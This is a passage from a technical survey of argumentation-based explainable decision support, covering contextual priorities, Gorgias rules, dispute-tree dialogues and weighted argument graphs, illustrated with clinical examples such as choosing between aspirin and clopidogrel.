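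Applied to the corrected list for clopidogrel, this gives three sets, each a complete reason for the rejection:

- {A, D, F}: clopidogrel is not safe because of the allergy, while aspirin is safe.
- {B, H}: clopidogrel is not cheap, while doing nothing is.
- {B, H′}: clopidogrel is not cheap, while aspirin is.

The published list would give only the first two arguments, leaving out the comparison between the two drugs' prices. Giving complete reasons also avoids the problem with the context explanation, because it presents the allergy together with the fact that aspirin is safe. It can also be much shorter. The example with 243 argument explanations would have only five complete reasons, one for each objection.

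The question can narrow the choice further. A doctor who asks why the program prefers aspirin to clopidogrel does not need to hear that doing nothing is cheap, so the program can leave out {B, H}. Such questions are called contrastive because they ask why one thing happened rather than another. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) found no earlier results on answering them for conclusions reached by argumentation, and proposed a method that works for any Dung-style framework.

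### How hard the explanations are to compute

Clopidogrel's graph is small enough to check by hand. In general, Fan and Toni find argument explanations by building every dispute tree for the rejected argument. A dispute tree records a debate between a proponent and an opponent. When building every tree takes too long, they suggest using just one. Removing the resulting set of arguments still makes the rejected argument admissible, but the set may include arguments that did not need to be removed.

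Niskanen and Järvisalo show that deciding whether an argument has a diagnosis of at most a given size is NP-complete. Deciding the same for a complete reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. So complete reasons, though more readable, can take more work to compute.

These results describe the worst case. Niskanen and Järvisalo tested their method for finding smallest complete reasons on 211 problems from a competition for argumentation programs, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. It solved more than 80% of them, while an earlier method solved about 40% when the reasons consisted of arguments and about 20% when they consisted of attacks.

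Ulbricht and Wallner (2021), in *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, apply the same idea to accepted arguments. A strong explanation is a set of arguments that keeps a conclusion acceptable whichever other arguments from the framework are added to it. In their example, researchers argue for holding a conference online to avoid spreading infection. One objection is that this is not the same as meeting in person, and the reply is that 2020 is an exception. Another argument, that flying harms the environment, attacks both the objection and the reply. An admissible set has to include an answer to the flying argument, such as the example's answer that a small research community has little effect on the climate. A strong explanation can omit this answer because the flying argument, if it stands, defeats the objection as well as the reply, so the case for meeting online survives either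 way.

This saving also requires more computation. A program can check quickly whether a set is admissible, but checking whether it is a strong explanation under admissibility is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which is comparable in difficulty to finding small complete reasons for rejection. Ulbricht and Wallner identify an easier case. If the conclusion belongs to the grounded extension, the whole extension is a strong explanation, and a program can compute it in polynomial time. This works for aspirin because the attacks in the blood-clot case never form a loop. However, the explanation may be much longer than necessary, since the grounded extension can include arguments unrelated to aspirin.

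Even the smallest possible explanation can be too long to read. For some of the competition problems that Niskanen and Järvisalo solved, the smallest explanation had more than 4,000 elements. Every problem whose smallest explanation had more than 50 elements came from one family of artificial test cases, so these sizes are weak evidence of how long explanations of real decisions would be.

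## When context changes which goals matter most

When the inhibitor runs out, the decision graph is not enough to choose between aspirin and doing nothing, because it does not record whether preventing a clot matters more than avoiding a bleed. Context can also change which matters more, and therefore the decision, without changing which goals aspirin meets. If the patient has just had a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open and on which clots form easily, preventing a clot would probably matter more. Avoiding a bleed might matter more if the patient were about to have surgery.

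Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable and Argumentation-based Decision Making with Qualitative Preferences*, set out a framework for decisions of this kind.

### Rules that rank sets of goals

A contextual priority rule has the form *s > s′ | T*, where *s* and *s′* are sets of goals and *T* is a set of facts about the situation. It means that *s* matters more than *s′* whenever all the facts in *T* hold. For the blood-clot case, a designer might write:

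- {lower clot risk} > {no harm from treatment} | {recent stent}
- {no harm from treatment} > {lower clot risk} | {surgery planned}

Two more rules, with no conditions, would put both of these goals above *cheap*.

The program compares each option with every rival. For every set of goals that the rival meets and the option misses, the option must meet a set that the rival misses and that matters at least as much. The program selects an option that passes this test against every rival.

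For the stent patient, the goal of *lower clot risk* now ranks above *no harm from treatment*. Aspirin meets the first goal but not the second, and doing nothing meets only the second, so aspirin is better than doing nothing. Clopidogrel also lowers the clot risk, but it is not cheap and has no advantage over aspirin to make up for that. The program therefore selects aspirin. For the surgery patient, the same comparison leads it to select doing nothing.

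A set of goals counts only if a priority rule mentions it. If the designer forgot to rank *cheap*, clopidogrel would tie with aspirin for the stent patient, even though this patient is allergic to clopidogrel. Neither drug achieves *no harm from treatment*, and their difference in price would no longer count.

In this framework, context affects only which goals matter most. Zeng and colleagues returned to the tables of ones and zeros to record which options meet which goals, so someone would again have to edit a table to account for an allergy. A program for the blood-clot case would need both the decision graph and the priority rules.

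### One table, two winners

The example in the paper has three options and three goals, and each option misses one goal.

| Option | g1 | g2 | g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | met | met | missed |
| d2 | met | missed | met |
| d3 | missed | met | met |

No option is dominant, and all three are weakly dominant. In a context called t1, the rules rank g1 above g2 and g2 above g3, so d1 wins. It misses g3, which both rivals meet, but it meets g2, which d2 misses, and g1, which d3 misses. Option d2's only advantage over d1 is g3, which matters less than g2. Option d3 can't make up for missing g1 because no goal outranks it.

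In context t4, the goals rank g3, g2, g1 from most to least important. d3 misses g1, which is now the least important goal, but makes up for it by meeting g3, which d1 misses, and g2, which d2 misses. The winner therefore changes from d1 to d3, although the table is the same.

The rules rank sets of goals because goals can matter more together than alone. In a third context, g1 is still the most important single goal, but another rule ranks {g2, g3} above {g1, g2}. Option d3 wins despite missing g1 because it is the only option that meets both g2 and g3.

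That extra rule exposes a slip in the formal definition, because it makes the program compare every set mentioned in any rule, even rules for other contexts. In t1, d3 meets the set {g2, g3} but d1 does not, and no rule that applies in t1 ranks anything above that set. Taken literally, the definition would select no option. The published answer follows if the program compares only the sets ranked by rules that apply in the current context.

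### Priorities as arguments

Zeng and colleagues translate these rules into assumption-based argumentation, much as the 2018 model did for dominance. The program assumes that an option is one of the most preferred. An objection is that a rival meets a set of goals that the option misses. The reply is that the option meets a more important set that the rival misses.

This reply assumes that the priority holds. Another argument can attack that assumption on the grounds that the context is absent, but the fact that the context is present defeats the attack. For the stent patient, the argument for aspirin holds up only because the stent is on file. Zeng and colleagues prove that the program selects an option exactly when the argument for it is admissible. An explanation can then cite the stent, as it could the allergy, because the fact appears in an argument that the decision depends on.

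The printed translation allows an attack based on a context's absence only if some fact or rule in the program could establish that context. If a patient's file contains nothing about stents, nothing can attack the stent priority, so the program would apply it to someone who has never had a stent. To fix this, the translation must allow any context that a priority rule mentions to be assumed absent.

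### The Alzheimer's experiment

Zeng and colleagues tested the framework on records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-term project that collects clinical, laboratory and brain-imaging data. In the diagnosis task, the program had to classify patients as normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. In the prognosis task, it had to predict whether a patient without dementia would progress to Alzheimer's within three years.

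The program diagnoses a new patient indirectly, by finding similar past patients. Those past patients are its options, and its goals are to match the new patient's features, such as a range of test scores or a gene variant. It picks the most similar past patient, sets that patient aside, and repeats the search until it has six. It then decides the new case by a vote among their known outcomes.

Zeng and colleagues derived the priorities from patient data instead of writing them by hand. They divided the patients by gender, education or age, and for each group trained an Extra Trees classifier, a model that combines many decision trees. The features that contributed most to each classifier's predictions became the most important goals for that group. The rankings for prognosis differed considerably between women and men.

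| Feature | Rank among 174 women | Rank among 260 men |
|---|---|---|
| questionnaire on everyday activities | 1 | 7 |
| APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's | 6 | 9 |
| delayed word recall, a test of short-term memory | 8 | 1 |

A strict ranking like this favors the past patient who matches the new one on the highest-ranked feature where the other past patient doesn't match. For a new female patient, a past patient who matches only on the questionnaire beats one who matches on everything except the questionnaire. Numerical weights would let matches on several less important features outweigh a match on a more important one.

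| Model | Diagnosis accuracy, 543 patients | Prognosis accuracy, 434 patients |
|---|---|---|
| priorities by education | 0.915 | 0.825 |
| priorities by age | 0.904 | 0.837 |
| priorities by gender | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| random forest | 0.911 | 0.839 |
| naive Bayes | 0.853 | 0.834 |

The education model was the most accurate of the three context models for diagnosis, but it correctly diagnosed only about two more patients than the random forest, a standard model that also combines decision trees. For prognosis, the education model was the least accurate of the three, and the best, the gender model, only equalled the random forest. Choosing the best of the three models after seeing the results slightly favours the new method.

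More seriously, the experiment lacks a control. Zeng and colleagues also ranked the features for all patients together, but they do not report the accuracy of a model that uses this single ranking. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a program can decide by explicit priorities and roughly match a standard model from 2020, but it gives no direct evidence that changing the priorities with context made the program more accurate.

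Accuracy also hides missed progressions, the errors that matter most in prognosis. The paper lists 116 patients who stayed free of dementia and 318 who progressed, but its other figures fit only if those numbers are swapped. With the numbers swapped, a program that predicted no progression for anyone would have an accuracy of 0.733. The gender model identified 66% of the patients who progressed, while naive Bayes identified 79% despite slightly lower overall accuracy.

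### A priority that nobody can justify

For a female patient, this program can output that the APOE gene matters more than her initial diagnosis because she is a woman, but it can't give a medical reason for that ranking. The ranking came from a classifier's importance scores, which measure only how useful each feature was for prediction in this set of patients.

Zeng and colleagues support this priority by citing medical studies that found a much stronger effect of APOE4 in women than in men. But the program does not contain those studies, and it would have applied the same priority if they had found the opposite. Zeng and colleagues also offer no comparable evidence for ranking the questionnaire first for women and seventh for men. A doctor who doubts that ranking can see exactly which priority to dispute, but the program contains no evidence for it.

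Learned rankings have a practical advantage over rules written by people, which can contradict each other. Each feature gets a single score, so the order within a group is always consistent. If the stent patient also needs surgery, both of the designer's rules apply, and each goal outranks the other. Aspirin and doing nothing can then each make up for what they miss, so the program selects both. Zeng and colleagues leave inconsistent priorities to future work.

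### Priorities over priorities in Gorgias

Gorgias, a system for argument-based decisions that has been freely available since 2003, was designed for such conflicts. In *Argumentation Based Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, Kakas and Moraïtis (2003) made the strength of an argument depend on the agent's context. Kakas, Maudet and Moraitis describe three levels of rules: rules for making decisions, priorities for normal circumstances, and priorities for exceptional contexts. Each priority ranks one argument above another and is itself the claim of an argument, so a further argument can rank one priority above another.

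Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis (2018), in *GORGIAS*, illustrate this with a shopping assistant that must buy lamb, pork, chicken or fish. The user prefers cheap food, and this week pork and chicken are the cheap ones. These rules decide between the two:

| Level | What the rule favours | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| decision | buying pork, buying chicken | main weekly shop |
| priority between decisions | pork over chicken | pork is cheap |
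| priority between decisions | chicken over pork | chicken is cheap |
| priority between priorities | the one for pork | winter |
| priority between priorities | the one for chicken | the chicken is local |
| one level higher | the local rule over the winter rule | always |

On price alone, pork and chicken tie. In Gorgias, an argument can attack another only if it is at least as strong. In winter, the argument for pork gains a priority that the argument for chicken lacks, so the argument for chicken cannot attack it back, and the assistant buys pork. If the chicken is also local, the argument for chicken gains its own priority, which conflicts with the winter one, and the last rule resolves the conflict in favour of chicken.

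A hospital could likewise set a rule for which context prevails when the stent patient needs surgery. But sometimes neither context should prevail. Kakas and colleagues describe a user who prefers lamb on special occasions and chicken when unwell, but fish when unwell on a special occasion. No program could derive the preference for fish from the other two, so someone has to supply it.

The method for building a Gorgias program is designed to find these gaps. An expert fills in a table with a row for each scenario and a column for each option, marking the options that suit each scenario. An authoring tool then searches for scenarios that could occur together and have conflicting preferences. More specific scenarios take precedence automatically. The expert can resolve the remaining conflicts or leave them open, in which case the program reports more than one acceptable option. This takes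 a lot of work in a large domain. A prototype for sorting patients at an eye clinic, built with an ophthalmologist in Paris, covered more than 80 diseases and already had over 3,000 rules in 2018.

rAIson, the commercial platform of Moraitis and colleagues, runs on Gorgias and collects the same information by asking questions in ordinary language. Their example is an agent that negotiates a salary. It refuses an offer that is merely close to the expected salary, unless planned yearly increases would bring the pay well above it within two years. The platform turns this into a default priority for refusing, a contextual priority for accepting, and a third rule that ranks the contextual priority higher. It currently supports several dozen options and several hundred decision rules. Moraitis and colleagues promise "absolute reliability" in the reasoning. That covers only the step from rules to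 decision: the platform would apply a mistaken priority just as reliably as a sound one.

### What a Gorgias explanation can cite

In *Application Level Explanations for Argumentation-based Decision Making*, Spanoudakis, Kakas and Koumi (2022) extract three kinds of information from the winning set of arguments. The decision rules give the reasons for the chosen option, and the priority rules show why those reasons take priority over the reasons for the other options. Any assumptions the program made become facts for the user to check.

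In one example, an assistant sorts social media posts for a user who wants political posts hidden, except positive ones from a manager, which are important. When the assistant hides a political post from the manager, it reports that the post is political and negative, and that this outweighs the manager's authorship. If nobody has recorded the post's tone, the assistant can assume it is negative and tell the user to confirm this. Confirming the tone matters because a positive post would have been important.

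Here the priorities are the user's own, so the user needs no further justification for them. In other applications, their authority depends on who supplied them. Medica, a Gorgias program that controls access to patient records, takes its rules from the law of an EU country. A doctor who is treating a patient gets limited access, but none if the patient has died. Spanoudakis and colleagues show that the program can cite the article and paragraph behind a decision, which gives anyone who wants to object a basis for doing so. It can also list the extra information that would secure a higher level of access.

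GAID, an assistant for gynaecologists, uses priorities set by medical experts. It covers 137 diseases and more than a thousand symptoms, findings and test results. Tanos, Yiangou and colleagues (2024), in *Gynaecological Artificial Intelligence Diagnostics (GAID)*, present it as a companion to the specialist, who makes the final decision. An explanation can show why the program rates one disease as more likely than another and suggest what to check, such as whether the patient has had an HPV vaccine. But a priority based on an expert's experience can't be justified by citing an article of law. Unless the developers also recorded the expert's reasons, a doctor who disagrees with the priority can learn only that another expert had a different view.

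### Values and audiences

In value-based argumentation, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced in 2003, the ranking depends on the audience instead of the situation. Each argument promotes a value, such as safety or economy, and each audience ranks the values in its own way. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

Suppose the argument for giving aspirin promotes preventing clots, the argument for doing nothing promotes avoiding harm from treatment, and each argument attacks the other. For an audience that ranks preventing clots higher, only the aspirin argument's attack succeeds, so that audience accepts giving aspirin. An audience with the opposite ranking accepts doing nothing. The two audiences can agree on every medical fact, and an explanation that cites the values shows them that they disagree about how to rank those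 values. If an argument is accepted under every ranking, a dispute about values gives no reason to reject it.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon used this idea to build a method for arguing about actions. A proposal states the circumstances, the action, the expected result, the goal it achieves and the value it promotes, and an opponent can question each part. In Atkinson and colleagues' version of the blood-clot case, an opponent could therefore question both the facts about the drugs and the ordering that left doing nothing as the only option.

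The basic theory has no rule that changes an audience's ordering when the patient has a stent, so a designer would have to supply a separate ordering for each context. Zeng and colleagues also point out that most methods of this kind use preferences to decide which attacks succeed. Their method instead puts the priorities into ordinary rules and assumptions, so existing argumentation software can run them without modification.

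An algorithm can also work backwards from a decision to preferences that would explain it. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) presents one that takes a set of accepted arguments and computes sets of preferences that would make them acceptable. Its suggested uses include justifying the output of decision-support and recommender systems. If a doctor has chosen aspirin over doing nothing, the algorithm could report a preference for the argument about clots. That explanation would be plausible but not faithful if the doctor had chosen aspirin out of habit.

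### Priorities learned from ethicists

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, derive their priorities from judgements about particular cases. Their agent, a robot that assists an elderly person, can charge its battery, remind the person to take medication, try to engage them if they have been immobile, warn them that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to a waiting position.

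The robot's sensors supply yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person has refused medication. A decision tree uses these facts to score each action on seven duties, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it. To learn how to trade the duties off, the developers asked ethicists which of two actions was preferable in a series of cases. A program then searched for general conditions that agreed with all these verdicts. It found ten clauses, each setting a minimum difference between two actions' scores on every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

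In one situation, the person has refused medication after a reminder, and the robot's battery is full. Clause 7 makes warning preferable to charging:

| Duty | Warn | Charge | Difference | Minimum in clause 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| maintain readiness | 0 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| minimise harm to the patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
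| minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| respect autonomy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| prevent persistent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any difference meets a minimum of −4, the lowest possible value. The clause therefore requires a clear advantage in avoiding harm and no disadvantage in preventing immobility, limits the loss on two other duties, and sets no effective limit on the remaining three. The clauses are the same in every situation, but context changes the scores and therefore which clauses an action satisfies.

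Liao and colleagues translate the scores and clauses into assumption-based argumentation and prove that the justified actions are the ones the robot would choose. The explanation for not charging is that avoiding harm by warning, even if it somewhat reduces the person's autonomy, outweighs keeping the robot ready. A critic can also see from the clause, which leaves out readiness, that the robot would still warn first if charging became far more urgent and the other scores stayed the same. In a second example, the battery is low and charging scores 2 for readiness, but the robot still chooses to warn.

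As in the Alzheimer's program, a machine learned these priorities from examples. But these examples record what ethicists thought the robot should do, so they can help to justify a priority as well as predict an outcome. The robot's explanations do not yet use them, because Liao and colleagues leave linking each clause to its original cases for future work. The robot can cite clause 7, but not the verdicts that produced it. With that link, a carer who asked why harm outweighs readiness could see the original cases and judge how closely they resemble the current case. The carer could also learn that no ethicist had considered a similar case, since a clause can cover pairs of actions that were not among the examples.

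## Defending the chosen option in a dialogue

The reasons a program gives for a choice often raise more questions. A doctor who hears that aspirin is safe may ask about the patient's gastritis, and then whether the hospital has any of the inhibitor left. A program can prepare for such questions with a dispute tree, which records every objection to a claim together with the proponent's replies.

### When a choice stands

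The top of a dispute tree holds the argument that the proponent wants to defend. Each of the proponent's arguments has all the arguments that attack it directly below it, and these belong to the opponent. Each of the opponent's arguments has at most one counterattack by the proponent below it. The tree is admissible if the proponent answers every attack and never relies on an assumption that one of the proponent's own replies attacks. Dung, Kowalski and Toni proved in 2006 that an argument is admissible exactly when it has at least one admissible tree, so such a tree shows that the claim at the top can be defended.

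The proponent has to answer every objection, but one good reply to each is enough. Suppose the inhibitor has run out and the proponent claims that aspirin is dominant. The opponent objects that aspirin is not safe and another option is. If the proponent replies that aspirin is safe, the opponent can cite the shortage, and the proponent has no answer. A better reply is that no other option is safe. The opponent can then respond only that clopidogrel is safe, which the proponent can defeat by citing the allergy. The other objection, about cost, fails because aspirin is cheap, so aspirin is dominant. One failed tree does not show that an option is not dominant, because different replies might have succeeded.

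A tree can also go on forever. In the dinner example, the proponent argues for eating at home, the opponent for the restaurant, the proponent for home again, and so on. This tree is admissible, but so is the one for the restaurant. The decision models avoid this kind of tie by having the proponent defend a claim that already compares the options, such as the claim that aspirin is dominant.

### Lean and argumentative explanations

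Fan and Toni offer two formats for readers with different needs. A lean explanation cites only goals, preferences and alternatives. An argumentative explanation is a dispute tree, so it also shows the reasoning that led to the decision.

In their example, a financial adviser recommends bonds instead of shares, unit trusts or real estate to a client who wants stability and low risk. A lean explanation is that bonds meet both goals. A longer one is that bonds bring regular income, which gives stability, and good diversity, which lowers risk. This version is still lean because it leaves out the test the bonds had to pass. In the argumentative version, the proponent claims that bonds meet every goal, and the opponent questions each goal in turn. The proponent answers by deriving stability from the income and low risk from the diversity, and the opponent has no reply.

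A program can derive the lean explanation from the ends of the tree's branches. The branches for bonds end in the proponent's replies that bonds meet *stability* and *low risk*, so the lean explanation consists of those two goals. Fan and Toni prove that the same approach works for other verdicts.

| Verdict on an option | Lean explanation | Source in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| strongly dominant | the goals it meets, which are all the goals | final replies that it meets a goal |
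| not strongly dominant | the goals it misses | unanswered objections that it misses a goal |
| dominant | the goals it meets and the goals it misses | final replies that it meets a goal, or that no other option does |
| not dominant | each goal it misses, with a rival that meets it | unanswered arguments that a rival meets a goal |

A rejected option has no admissible tree, so the program uses one that leaves as few objections unanswered as possible.

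The program also has to pick the right tree for an option that succeeds. Suppose a visitor to London can choose only between the John Howard Hotel, which is near but not cheap, and the Ritz, which is neither near nor cheap. The John Howard is dominant. If the opponent objects that it is not near, the proponent can reply either that it is near or that no other option is. Both replies work, but the second would make the program list *near* as a goal that the hotel does not meet. Fan and Toni prevent this by choosing a tree whose final arguments rest on as few assumptions as possible. The first reply rests on no assumptions, because it is a fact that the hotel is near.

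The resulting lean explanation is that the John Howard meets *near* and misses *cheap*. A visitor might wonder why a hotel that misses a goal was chosen. The tree includes the reply that no other option is cheap either.

### Answering only what the listener asks

A full dispute tree covers every objection, including many that the user would never raise. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a selective format, the explaining dialogue, to their 2020 framework. The program, as proponent, presents only the branches that the user, as opponent, challenges. Formally, the dialogue comes from a partial dispute tree, an admissible tree with some branches cut off.

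The example comes from the Alzheimer's program, which makes predictions from similar past patients using priorities it learned from data. For patient 675, the program selects case 1097 as the most similar. The user objects that case 98, unlike case 1097, has the same baseline diagnosis as the patient. The program replies that case 1097 has APOE gene variants similar to the patient's, that case 98 does not, and that the gene matters more than the diagnosis. The user disputes this ranking by claiming that the patient is not a woman. The program answers that she is, which ends the dialogue.

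During the dialogue, the program keeps a list of the assumptions behind the user's objections. The first objection adds the assumptions that case 1097 does not match on diagnosis and that it has no advantage over case 98 to make up for this. The reply about the gene attacks only the second assumption, but that is enough to defeat the objection, so the program deletes both. The next objection adds the assumption that the patient is not a woman, which the program deletes because she is. A dialogue is successful if the list is empty at the end.

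The rankings that Zeng and colleagues publish put the gene above the diagnosis for both sexes. The gene is in the top nine for both, while the diagnosis ranks ninth for women and falls outside the top nine for men. So the patient's sex determines which rule the program cites but not which of these two risk factors counts more, even though it seems to determine both. If patient 675 had been a man, the user's objection about the diagnosis would still have failed. The user cannot learn this from the dialogue, because it doesn't include the ranking for men.

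### What a successful dialogue proves

Zeng and colleagues prove that an explaining dialogue is successful exactly when its claim is admissible in a framework containing only the rules, assumptions and contraries that the two sides have stated. A claim can pass this test and still fail when the program uses all the information it has.

For example, suppose a patient has no allergies, the inhibitor is in stock, and a program claims that clopidogrel is dominant. The doctor objects that clopidogrel is unsafe while aspirin is safe. The program replies that clopidogrel is safe too, and the doctor raises no other objection. The dialogue is successful, but the claim is false, because aspirin is also cheap and clopidogrel is not.

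The definition of a partial dispute tree rules out this dialogue, since a program may cut branches only from an admissible tree. If the program follows that rule, the branches it leaves out also contain good replies. But the doctor sees only the dialogue, which would look the same if the program had broken the rule. Someone would have to inspect the full tree or recompute the decision to check whether the program followed it.

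Fan, Toni and colleagues (2014) close this gap with an earlier kind of dialogue in *Dialogical Two-Agent Decision Making with Assumption-based Argumentation*. Two agents with different information have to decide together, such as two hospitals discussing a patient. Under a "thorough" strategy, the dialogue contains everything either agent knows that is relevant to the claim. If the claim is admissible in the dialogue, it is then also admissible in the agents' combined knowledge.

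In an example from Fan and colleagues, two agents are choosing somewhere to stay in London. Both know that the student halls cost £50, but only one knows that they are in South Kensington, which counts as near. That agent also suggests the John Howard Hotel, which is near and costs £70. It considers £70 cheap, but the other agent disagrees. Each agent has a public trust score, and the view of the second agent prevails because its score is higher. The halls are therefore the only dominant option. If £70 had counted as cheap, the hotel would have tied with them. The agents state their disagreement in the dialogue but resolve it using the trust scores, without arguing about what counts as cheap.

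Thorough dialogues lack the brevity that makes explanatory dialogues useful. Their guarantee also covers only what the two agents know, so both could still be missing an important fact.

### Turning a tree into sentences

The dialogue about patient 675 consists of 15 formal statements, which Zeng and colleagues paraphrase in English. *An Explainable Multi-Attribute Decision Model based on Argumentation* (Zhong, Fan and colleagues, 2019) shows how a program can write such text by filling in templates with material from a dispute tree.

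Their program helps lawyers find the past theft case most similar to a new one. The options are past cases, and the goals are the new case's features. Among the weakly dominant cases, it prefers those with the fewest "redundant" attributes, which here means features that the new case lacks.

In the worked example, the new defendant was an adult who stole goods of extremely high value, which were later found. Past cases 97 and 1962 both match on age and value, but the defendant in case 1962 was also an accessory, unlike the new defendant, so the program ranks case 97 higher. To explain this, the program searches the tree for an argument that case 1962 is worse and puts its contents into a template, rather than translating the whole tree. The resulting explanation is that case 97 is better because it has fewer redundant attributes, with the accessory role as the example. Zhong and colleagues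 prove that the explanation presents one case as better than another exactly when the program ranks that case higher.

Even with this proof, errors in the data can mislead the reader. The table behind the example does not record that the stolen goods in case 1962 were found, but Zhong and colleagues later showed lawyers a description of the same case that includes this fact. With that feature added, case 1962 would match the new case on all three features and beat case 97. The choice matters because the defendant in case 1962 received seven years in prison, while the defendants in case 97 and the new case each received ten. A lawyer who read only the generated text would have no reason to check whether the goods were found, because the text mentions only the accessory role.

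Zhong and colleagues tested the program with 33 lawyers and judges in the Chinese cities of Guangzhou and Foshan. Each participant considered three new cases, with three possible matches for each. Of those who named a most similar case, 84% to 97% chose the same one as the program, depending on the task. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the usefulness of the generated text at 3.85 on average and the dispute trees at 3.40. The difference was only just statistically significant (t = 2.08, with a threshold of 2.04).

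The participants had a basic introduction to the trees but no training in navigating them, so the comparison may understate how useful the trees are to experienced readers. The ratings also measure only how useful people found the explanations, not whether the text helped anyone understand the recommendation or notice a mistake in it.

### Finding where two accounts diverge

A dispute tree helps little if the user and the program disagree about the facts, because no argument can attack a fact. The two first need to find out where their information differs.

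Dennis and Oren (2022) designed a dialogue for this purpose in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*. A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent has goals and beliefs about the world, and it commits to plans for achieving its goals. In the simplified version they study, each plan has a condition and a priority. The agent updates its beliefs from new information, carries out a plan with the highest priority among those whose conditions hold, and starts again.

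Running the agent produces a trace, a record of its beliefs, plans and actions at each step. The user may have a different trace in mind. In the dialogue, the two sides reveal their traces bit by bit until they find a difference or establish that the traces match. They may disagree about the agent's initial beliefs, the information it received, the plans it had or the priorities of those plans.

One of their example programs controls a Mars rover, which drives to a waypoint, continues to a second location and drills for a sample. It makes each drive only if it believes the terrain is safe. Suppose the rover stops at the waypoint, although its operator expected it to drill. The dialogue could show that the rover's trace matches the one the operator expected until the rover reaches the waypoint, where it stops believing the terrain is safe but the operator still believes it is. The operator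 then knows to check the terrain or the sensors rather than the drill.

The dialogue does not determine who is right about the terrain. Dennis and Oren give it no formal basis in argumentation, and they leave open how either side should revise its beliefs afterwards. If there are several disagreements, the two sides can update their beliefs and run the dialogue again.

The operator's question of why the rover stopped instead of drilling is contrastive. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari) answers such questions about BDI agents using an execution trace and the conditions of the agent's plans.

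### Choosing the type of explanation by argument

A program that can explain itself in several ways has to choose one for each listener. In *Clash of the Explainers*, Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023) propose making this choice by argument too, based on what the listener needs and the strengths and weaknesses of each explanation method.

In their example, an estate agency uses a machine-learning model to predict house prices, and a seller asks why the prediction is lower than expected. The agency can choose between two ways to explain it. LIME shows how much each feature, such as the number of balconies, influenced the prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different prediction, such as adding a balcony to bring the house into the seller's desired price range.

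The agency writes its preferences as Gorgias rules. Short explanations and trustworthiness count in favour of a method, and heavy computation counts against it. The amount of computation matters more than shortness, and trustworthiness matters more than the amount of computation. A method is trustworthy if it is stable, but not if an attacker can manipulate it. Methnani and colleagues conclude that the agency should reject LIME, which attackers can manipulate to hide biases, and use a counterfactual explanation. This kind of explanation suits the seller, who had a particular price in mind.

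The printed rules, however, lead to the opposite choice. Under them, the program rejects a method only if it requires heavy computation. LIME is listed as requiring little, and it gives short explanations, so the program would select it. Counterfactual explanations are listed as requiring heavy computation, and the program cannot treat them as trustworthy without a fact establishing that they are stable, so it would reject them. To get the published answer, the agency would have to add that fact and a rule against untrustworthy methods that takes priority over the rule for short explanations.

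Anyone who can read the rules can find this mistake, which supports the proposal by Methnani and colleagues to show people how the program chose an explanation. The proposal would also let the seller see that the agency's wish to save on computing influenced the choice. A seller who received only the explanation about the balcony would learn about neither the mistake nor the agency's wish. The proposal still needs testing with real listeners, and it assumes that the program already has accurate information about what each listener knows and wants.

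## Weighing arguments by strength

In the systems described so far, an argument either survives or fails, and a single unanswered objection defeats it. Weighted argument graphs instead give each argument a degree of strength, so several good arguments for an option can outweigh an unanswered objection.

### From base scores to a final strength

A weighted argument graph, or quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), has attack links, support links, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. The base score expresses how credible or important the argument is before the others are considered. An expert can set it, or a program can take it from data or a language model. A formula then turns the base scores into final strengths. If the graph has no loops, the calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose final strength is their base score, and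 follows the links from there to the options.

A common formula is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which dates from 2016. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, set it out for an argument with base score v₀:

- The combined attack is vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ), where v₁ to vₙ are the final strengths of the attackers. It is 0 if there are none.
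- The combined support, vₛ, comes from the supporters in the same way.
- If the attack is stronger, the final strength is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ).
- If the support is stronger, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ).
- If the two are equal, the base score stands.

Each extra attacker closes only part of the remaining gap to 1, so the combined attack cannot exceed 1. The difference between support and attack then determines how far the base score moves towards 1 or 0.

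In this example, which uses invented scores, aspirin has a base score of 0.5, and the program recommends any treatment with a final score of at least 0.5. Two arguments support aspirin: it makes clots less likely (0.6), and the patient has a recent stent (0.5). The patient's history of gastritis (0.7) is an argument against it. A second patient differs only in having no stent.

| | Patient with a stent | Patient without a stent |
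|---|---|---|
| combined support | 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.6 |
| combined attack | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| final strength of aspirin | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 |
| recommended? | yes | no |

Dejl and colleagues build one general graph for each treatment and attach a condition to each argument. In their brain-tumour example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a brain area with a vital function or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. The program uses the patient's context to delete the arguments whose conditions are not met, then runs DF-QuAD on the rest.

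Deleting arguments can remove the most useful part of the explanation. The second patient's graph contains only the benefit against clots and the history of gastritis, but the first patient has both of these too and gets aspirin. To explain the difference, the program must also list the arguments that were deleted because of the patient's facts.

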